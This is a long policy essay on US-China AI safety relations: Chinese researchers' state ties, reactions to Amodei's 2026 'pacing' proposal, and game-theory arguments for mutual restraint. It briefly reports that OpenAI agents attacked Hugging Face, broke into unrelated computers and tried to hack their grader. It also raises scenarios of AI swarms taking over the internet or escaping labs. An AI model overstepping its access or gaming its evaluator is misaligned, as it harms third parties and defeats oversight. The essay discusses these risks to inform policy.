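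The objection to foreign money would stand even if the law were looser. Suppose an American foundation funds a Chinese institute that advises Beijing to slow its AI development. The United States restricts chip sales to China, and its president has said he means to stay ahead. A Chinese security official would see a rival paying for advice that helps the rival, whether or not the advice was sound. The institute's staff would come under suspicion. Other Chinese scientists who had reached the same view on their own might keep quiet to avoid being associated with the institute, so the funding could leave China with fewer advocates of caution.

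Nobody seems to have run this experiment with AI safety, so the argument is a prediction. China's reaction to an American proposal in September 2026 makes it plausible. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate on pacing. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper *China Daily* called it a self-serving bid for profit. Amodei had paid nobody in China, but the proposal looked suspect simply because it came from an American company with a commercial interest.

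Some Chinese researchers react in the same way. That month Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote in a personal blog post that if Anthropic alone controlled the most advanced AI, it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that the comments were overwhelmingly supportive. People like Liu are those whom the organisers of an outreach programme would most want to reach. According to the article, they have closer contact with American AI researchers than almost anyone else in China, and are starting to conclude that anti-Chinese ideology motivates those Americans.

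Americans can also infer that advice is an attack when it has foreign funding and would slow their country down. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, alleges that donors tied to China and Europe are behind a foreign influence campaign against American data centres, and it counts opposition to AI export controls among the signs. The group is partisan and its claims need independent checking.

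### Dialogue and home-grown work

Supporters of engagement reply that it does not require foreign money in Chinese institutions, since participants in an unofficial dialogue keep their own employers. Such contact has continued through years of poor US-China relations. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China Focus adds that this contact between scholars does not amount to cooperation between governments.

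Chan's *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will act on AI safety once they regard it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, as happened with climate change. Chan thinks China reached a turning point on climate in the late 2000s and its policymakers now sincerely believe in the danger. As evidence, he cites efforts to move away from coal, which China has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel and cement. Energy security alone would not explain either effort.

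The climate comparison gives some hope that the Chinese government can be convinced of a risk, but less hope that it would accept limits on AI. China benefited from acting on climate change because clean energy reduced its dependence on imported oil and gave it an export industry. A cap on AI training would bring no such benefits.

Advocates of AI safety in China can truthfully say that the concern has local roots. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and the new hub at Tsinghua is a Chinese institution, whatever institutions it was modeled on. This answers most of the objection about money. But someone still has to pay for the flights and rooms for the dialogues, and local groups short of funds will be tempted to look abroad, as CMLKevin and Sun did when they invited donations on an English-language forum.

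Chinese experts' own concern about AI risk may also produce results that foreign safety researchers did not intend. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese expert who shares that view can sincerely support strict testing and still oppose any slowdown.

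### Four kinds of researcher with state ties

Outsiders could also try to recruit well-placed Chinese researchers to join a project or carry an idea to officials. But researchers with "state ties" are in very different positions, and an approach that makes sense with one could be useless or reckless with another.

Advisers to officials have the best access to policy, and the clearest example is Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. According to *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some affiliation with the government, which gives them a more direct route into policy than many British or American ones. Xue's paper with Hinton and Bengio shows that an adviser can warn of extinction in public. Attacking a leadership decision in front of foreigners would be much riskier, because an adviser's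 influence depends on being asked to advise again.

What an adviser hears may well reach a ministry. That is the reason to tell an adviser about a new test for deception, and also why it would be a serious mistake to discuss a weakness in an American laboratory's security with the same person.

Senior scientists at state laboratories have a more technical kind of influence. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which ChinaTalk calls arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. Someone in his position can decide what a laboratory tests and help set safety standards. Huang Tiejun heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts both Zhou and Huang among the Chinese scientists who speak most openly about safety.

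In a 2024 speech Zhou proposed a "45-degree line", on which capability and safety rise together at the same rate. Labenz found that Chinese researchers have organised much of their thinking around it, and that few dispute that China is currently below the line. A laboratory director who invokes the line can ask for much more safety research without asking for less capability. Zhou could hardly ask for less capability, because his laboratory, like Huang's, also builds models. A foreign partner therefore has to expect that some shared methods will make Chinese models more capable as well as safer.

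The foreign partner also runs risks at home. The Beijing Academy is under American trade restrictions. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (December 2025) publicised a report linking two other Chinese laboratories to state surveillance. These laboratories had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, and the report named MIT, Stanford and Oxford among the collaborators. A safety researcher who works with a state laboratory could be named in a similar report, even if the project is harmless.

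A former official like Fu Ying, once a vice foreign minister, knows how Chinese diplomats will read a proposal and can speak about it more freely than they can. Her standing at home probably depends on staying close to official positions, so a foreigner may struggle to tell her own opinion from a message that Beijing wants delivered. Information from these conversations is almost meant to reach the state, but this is fairly safe because they are about what governments might accept and rarely about how to build a model.

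Chinese-born researchers abroad are the largest group and have the least access to officials. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number stay there to work. Most of those who left earlier have not returned. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment checked on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American universities and companies in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions.

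These researchers can legally speak freely about AI in the countries where they live, and many have classmates in Chinese laboratories. They can explain a technical result to those friends better than any translated essay could. But they do not sit on Chinese committees, and people in China may regard them as Americans. They have no routine duty to report to a Chinese ministry, though American officials have sometimes treated them as if they did.

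### Laws and suspicion on both sides

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep the secrets of that work. Because the duty applies to every citizen, whatever their field, it is not evidence that any particular person spies, and most researchers may never receive a request. But the law means that a Chinese citizen cannot credibly promise a foreign partner that they would refuse one.

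In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return whom they had met. If so, a Chinese company scientist who attends a meeting in California may have to brief officials about it, even if they never wanted to inform on anyone.

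80,000 Hours notes that studying abroad for more than six months may also disqualify a Chinese applicant from certain public-sector jobs, such as police posts. In March 2021, Chinese authorities sanctioned several European scholars and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials.

In May 2020 the United States barred Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it linked to China's programme for putting civilian technology to military use. Since September 2020 Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI and other sensitive subjects. Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder for American researchers to get a security clearance. People have told 80,000 Hours that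 even visiting China might rule someone out of some Western government jobs.

Some of the suspicion was unfounded. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative to combat economic espionage. Many of the cases against academics concerned paperwork about foreign ties and involved no spying. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding Chinese connections in a grant application. They dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022. Chen lost a year of work and said afterwards that he was wary of applying for federal money.

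Such cases harm the people accused and also discourage others. A Chinese-born scientist in the United States who has seen one will hesitate to attend a safety workshop in Beijing, and may be right to. As a result, the people best able to explain each country's research to the other have the most reason to stay away.

### Who keeps access

Even a researcher with excellent access may be less useful than outsiders hope, because advisers may have to keep quiet about some of their views to keep that access. Suppose ten professors advise a ministry and four of them think China should cap the size of training runs. Three say so, and the ministry stops inviting them. The fourth keeps quiet. A foreigner who meets the seven remaining advisers will hear no support for a cap and may conclude that Chinese experts reject the idea. The ministry will hear no support either. If the foreigner persuades another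 of the seven, that person will also have to choose between speaking up and remaining an adviser.

How strongly this applies in China depends on the subject. Warnings about AI itself seem safe, since Zeng Yi signed the call to pause AI experiments and sits on an AI governance committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology. Political subjects are more dangerous. The professor whom Labenz asked about lunchtime estimates had not read "AI 2027" and called it "too political", and Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, broke off a remark about communism because he worried it would not pass the censors. It is therefore much easier for a Chinese adviser to discuss the danger of an AI that deceives its developers than the danger of a race that the leadership has chosen to run.

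Selection also affects whom foreigners meet. The people who represent CnAISDA are good at talking to foreigners, but visitors learn little from them about what the NDRC or the army thinks. State institutions also reward credentials and seniority. ChinaTalk contrasts them with American non-profits, where a young researcher can spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any company considers important. In China, a researcher with an unpopular idea has to wait, or give it up, before reaching a position where officials would listen.

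Even if researchers persuade an official that AI should be restrained, the official can act on that view only while the leadership shares it. *Local detours on a narrow path* points to Chinese financial regulators that gave up their apparent independence when the political climate changed, and expects AI regulators to do the same. The CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology already enforce rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly.

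### What practitioners advise

80,000 Hours still recommends careers in this area to people who are a good fit. It suggests technical safety research, policy work inside AI companies, think-tank research and translation, and it says the work requires strong Mandarin and patience. Citizenship matters most in jobs close to the Chinese government. A mix of nationalities is often an advantage for work on coordination between China and the West.

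The guide expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because success depends on several conditions holding at once. The person would need good judgement and would have to be in the right position at the right moment. The risks would also have to be real, and the coordination problem would have to be solvable but unlikely to be solved without extra effort. The guide still recommends the work because the impact could be very large if all these conditions hold.

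The guide advises people to join a Chinese AI company for safety work only if its leaders already care about the risks, because it is hard to change attitudes from inside. Someone who joins hoping to persuade its leaders might only speed up the technology. Working at a company under American trade restrictions, such as Zhipu or Huawei, may also make it harder to get a US security clearance later.

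80,000 Hours warns most firmly against acting alone. One person who misjudges a contact or publishes the wrong thing can damage trust that many others took years to build, so it tells newcomers to consult experienced people first and to hold back even when they feel sure. Recruitment calls for the same caution. Approaching researchers in a way they could not mention to their employers would endanger them and confirm what the security services already suspect.

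## The view that slowing down is too risky: Washington's reasons and Beijing's

In the autumn of 2026, the head of a leading American AI company asked his industry to slow down, but neither Washington nor Beijing agreed. American officials feared that the United States would lose its lead over China, while Chinese state media suspected that the proposal was meant to keep China behind.

### A slowdown limited by the lead

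Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei 2026). He says that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from models that were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone. He changed his mind because AI systems had, since about the summer, been doing much more of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents broke into computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

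Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could use a network of hijacked machines to take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies that paced themselves would take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it was.

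Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would admit independent evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets others watch the company but does not slow it down. An agreement among competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver.

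Amodei set out four levels of ambition for talks with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. Just below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought this limit was at the very edge of what is possible and compared it to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

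*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the condition that matters most for China the "China clause". Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, he argued, the Chinese projects will pull ahead and run the risks that the slowdown was meant to avoid. Even if nothing goes wrong, he wrote, China could then dominate the democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

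Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies keep their pace. If the Americans take six months longer than planned over their next models, they will still be three months ahead. If they take twelve months longer, they will be three months behind. The size of the lead therefore limits how long they can slow down without falling behind. Amodei wants to widen it by tightening chip controls, improving security at the laboratories and cracking down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China by more than the United States slows itself, but this makes the plan much harder for Beijing to accept.

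Other American executives partly supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to be paced and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

### The speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) discussed what Congress should do. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

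Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

- Companies assess a model's risks before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
- A government agency or an approved third party tests and audits models, and the authorities can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
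- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help to build anything. Without it, a company that finishes a strong new model can use it to build the next one the same day. The wait slows each round of self-improvement and gives human researchers time to study the new model first. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

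Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety and security research. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it needs the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. It has moved several dozen technical staff to this work and is moving more than a hundred others. Small-scale research on new models continues.

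According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China.

The legal waiting period could delay a company much more. If a company finished two qualifying models a year and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would lose 120 to 180 days a year, or four to six months. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-month lead would be gone within 12 to 18 months. The loss would probably be smaller, since the company could keep working with its older models during each wait. Still, an agency that kept extending the wait because a model looked dangerous could use up the whole lead, and it would then have to choose between Amodei's speed limit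 and his China clause.

Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested a way to measure progress that could help with pacing. The measure is the perplexity of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten.

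A single number like this could show whether progress is speeding up. But companies can make a model much more capable after pretraining, by training it further on tasks or giving it better tools, without changing its base perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss those gains.

### Washington's case

President Trump had already rejected the idea in September. Within three days of Amodei's first essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on a visit to Ireland. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

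Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. They disagree about whether the United States can risk giving up any of its lead for safety, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. If officials believe it is nine months and it is really three, a six-month slowdown would put China ahead, and the United States may be unable to regain the lead if AI does speed up its own development. A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, and Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

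Trump's question about regulation also has a serious answer in the work of the economist George Stigler, who argued long ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's plan. He says that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors. He also says Amodei has not considered who would control the officials with the power to switch models off.

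Some analysts who take the danger more seriously than Trump does are also unsure about slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, especially if governments carry it out badly. They recommend that the government decide now at what point automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

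Trump's objection to international rules goes further than his objection to a slowdown. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, which China hosted in Shenzhen, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" or anything to "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation’ of AI* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

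For Trump, a global regulator would give rivals a say over an industry in which his country leads. His government works with other countries on AI when doing so strengthens the American position. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Trump's government has also accepted some safety measures, such as the incident channel with China and a voluntary accord with American AI companies.

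American AI law may tighten. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders want an AI bill but may get a chilly response from the White House. Such a law could impose a 60-day wait on American companies but not on Chinese ones.

### Beijing's case

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the September essay as fearmongering two days after it appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all". In the remarks Xinhua quotes, he did not say what China would do if American companies slowed down.

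The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party, was harsher and made the full "Cold War playbook" charge. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's claim that the proposal was an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance.

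The charge is partly accurate. Under the plan, Chinese companies would still have trouble buying advanced chips, and the controls might tighten. Companies in democracies would write the common standards, and China would hear about them afterwards. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. A Chinese official who fully accepted the warnings about the danger could still conclude that China was being asked to stay behind in return for very little. The official might add that an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the Americans should start with their own laboratories.

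Anthropic's finances made Chinese readers more suspicious. In June, the company called for laboratories to slow down or pause frontier research. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier for a share listing at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Whether the argument for a pause is right does not depend on the company's motive. A company that only wanted to impress investors would also have little reason to hold back its next model for six weeks, although it might benefit from a reputation for caution.

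Some Western writers see the same Cold War logic, so the complaint is not just Chinese propaganda. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* is about a June 2026 essay in which Amodei argued for a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to their adversaries. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, says Amodei is agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

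Beijing's own proposals concern who gets AI and who writes the rules. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In November 2025 Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that it could set governance rules and make AI "a public good for the international community", and Chinese officials said it could have its headquarters in Shanghai. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), which carries a Reuters report of the speech, does not mention a list of members, any power to enforce the rules or any limit on training.

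China's offer is attractive to a country with no frontier laboratory, because the country would get models it could download for free and a say in the rules. Washington offers a place in an American supply chain or, under Amodei's plan, rules written by others. China would also benefit, since more people would use Chinese models and the United States would have less influence in a UN forum than in talks among its allies.

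However, open sharing does nothing to slow dangerous development, and it could make a later restriction harder, since nobody can recall the copies. Washington has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. It also worries about losing its lead, which the wider access China is offering could shrink. Amodei's proposal for a slower race may meet a similar objection in Beijing, because China is behind.

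### Would the other side stop?

Both governments' refusals to slow down depend on a guess that the other country would keep going. Beijing has better evidence for its guess, because Trump said in China that the United States would keep going, and American companies have kept releasing models. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

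The evidence about China is weaker. The Foreign Ministry dismissed an essay by an American executive, but the American government has not offered a matching slowdown for China to accept or reject. China's domestic rules show that its government will burden AI companies when it sees a reason to. But Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, and policymakers there seem to think the worst dangers are still far off. China probably would not stop today just because the United States did. It might agree to slow down if both countries did, but nobody has tested this.

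Even if China kept going, it might gain less than Washington fears, because Chinese developers rely partly on American work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States would not lose its lead by adopting safety rules. It describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China works to catch up in chip production and expects to do best in applications, such as AI in factories. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

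This argument works better against the fear that China would gain a large lead than against the fear that the United States would lose its own. China can close much of the gap by copying what American laboratories have built. Once it has caught up, it has to find the next advance by itself, with fewer chips. An American slowdown could therefore shrink the lead fairly quickly and still leave China struggling to move far ahead. The argument gets weaker as Chinese laboratories automate more of their own research.

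### Why the follower refuses

Even a Chinese government that feared AI would have a reason to refuse a slowdown that depends on an American lead. In the earlier example, the Americans lead by nine months and slow down by six. China would still be nine months behind if it also slowed down by six months, but only three months behind if it refused.

China would accept only if its own slowdown made the world enough safer. Beijing should weigh the harm a disaster would do to China, multiplied by how much a Chinese slowdown would reduce its probability, against the value of the catching up it would give up. It should accept if the first is greater. Anyone in Beijing who believes Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins will see enormous value in each month of catching up. Chinese scientists who warn about loss of control are trying to raise Beijing's estimate of the harm.

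A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express summarises, models such a race between two players using four parameters: the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how unsure they are that there is a prize to win. The values of these parameters determine which of four situations follows.

| Situation | What the players do |
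|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up |

The columnist thinks Amodei assumes Subversion in his essay, because he expects China to keep going and wants chip controls to stop it from catching up. But in the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect.

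Amodei could answer that if chip controls keep China from catching up, American companies can slow down safely whether or not Beijing agrees. This is a good answer to concerns about military advantage, but it does less to address the risk of accidents. A Chinese company short of chips and desperate to catch up might test its models less, and an AI that escaped from its laboratory would endanger Americans too.

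A larger lead might also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to human-level general AI. This scenario is speculative, but Amodei's budget of time does not account for the risk.

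The reply is that without a lead there would be no time to spend on safety at all. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, so he argued that the United States should first use export controls to build a lead. If it were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe, though he added that this might not work. Anthropic makes the same argument in a paper on the US–China balance in 2028, where it says that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their advantage. Fist and colleagues add that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

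The reply is persuasive only if someone uses the lead for safety. In the interview Amodei imagined using a quarter of it, and Anthropic's six weeks are about a quarter of a six-month lead, so his company has roughly followed his example. But the lead over China belongs to the whole American industry, and no single company can use all of it, because a company that slows down alone will fall behind OpenAI or Google long before it falls behind DeepSeek. To use the rest of the lead for safety, the companies would need either permission to slow down together or a law that bound them all, and Trump opposes slowing down. As things stand, China bears the full burden of the chip controls, while American companies use most of the time the controls were supposed to provide to build the next model.

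Other critics doubt that a few months would be enough, even if everyone used them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But his reasoning about China implies that the United States could stop only for as long as its lead lasted, unless China stopped too.

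## The view that a binding agreement is needed and possible

Supporters of a treaty think China could be persuaded to stop, because both governments would be safer if neither raced. Some want only to prepare the tools for a slowdown, while others want a worldwide halt that might last decades. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter against superintelligence that drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The signatories wanted governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

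### Why racing could be a mistake even for the winner

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a bad bet for governments that care only about their own interests. AGI means AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They make this argument while at first granting four assumptions held by advocates of a race: someone can build AGI soon; rivals are racing or soon will be; the first country to control AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate every other state; and everyone else's security depends on which country that is.

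One reason for a binding agreement is that an AI race could end badly in several independent ways. An AI might escape control. A small group might use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival might start a war to stop the leader from finishing. Repeated disruptions might wear society down until it collapsed, or people might gradually hand decisions to machines until nobody could take them back. Technical work on alignment mainly addresses the first of these dangers. Addressing the others also requires laws, agreements and public debate, which need time and openness that a race reduces.

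A race also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop, and a racing developer has a strong reason not to. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether leading in AI would let a country dominate the others. It might need a large lead, which is hard to keep because rivals can steal models, distil them or sabotage data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader's advantage might grow, but the chance that nobody controlled the result would also grow.

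They summarise the argument with made-up payoffs for two countries and revise them as they go.

| Step in the argument | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Here each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

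Only the order of the numbers matters. The last revision is the easiest to dispute because it assumes that rivals can cooperate well enough to make joint restraint more valuable. But if leading brings less power than people think, falling behind should also hurt less, and the table leaves out this point in favour of restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. In 2025 they thought the race had not started, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and many leading models were open-weight. Trump's talk of winning AI has made that view harder to defend.

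They are unsure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. It might gain time, but it could end in missile strikes on data centres. They prefer cooperation and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed it during the Cold War.

### How much danger makes restraint worthwhile

An example that includes a probability can show how likely a catastrophe has to be before a country should hold back, which the table does not. All the payoffs here are invented.

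Two countries each decide whether to race. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each gets 6 if neither races and 4 if both do. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which leaves both with −100 instead. A country that races alone can therefore expect 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 10 − 110p.

| A country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
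|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −100p |
| Race | 10 − 110p | 4 − 104p |

If the other country holds back, holding back too is worth 6, and racing is worth less than that once the probability of catastrophe, p, exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent. But if the other country races, racing is better by 4 − 4p, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain, because a country that holds back alone faces the same risk and also falls behind.

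At a risk of 5 per cent, each country gets 6 if both hold back. A country that broke away to race alone would get only 4.5, so neither gains by doing so. If both race, each gets −1.2, but a country that stopped alone would get −5, so neither gains by stopping first. Two governments that fully understood the danger could therefore keep racing because each expected the other to.

Leaders must be persuaded of the danger, but each also needs assurance that the other will hold back. At a risk of 5 per cent, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 72 per cent likely to do the same. At 10 per cent, the figure falls to 34 per cent, so a more fearful leader needs less assurance. But both leaders have to be afraid enough. If Beijing put the risk at 2 per cent, its expected payoff from racing alone would be 7.8, and it would race even if it were sure that Washington would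 hold back.

The example leaves out a lot. It has only two countries, which choose once and simultaneously whether to race, with no intermediate option. They have the same payoffs, although in reality the United States is ahead. Most importantly, the example assumes that p is the same whether one country races or both do.

A second racer would probably add to the danger, because more systems could fail and both developers would hurry. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent with one racer and 9 per cent with two. If both race, the outcome for each is worth about −5.4, while holding back alone is worth −5, so a country should hold back even if its rival races. But a leader with no one close behind might take enough care to cut the risk to 2 per cent, which would give it a reason to race even if its rival held back.

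### What the employees asked for

AI companies also face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies might be close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to control the pace of AI development.

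The letter's single request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signatories were urging the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was closer to the text, writing that they wanted to be able to slow it down if that ever became necessary.

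One copy of the letter lists 1,171 names, and the blogger Simon Willison later gave a count of 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the wording allowed such a broad range of people to sign, because they didn't have to agree on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

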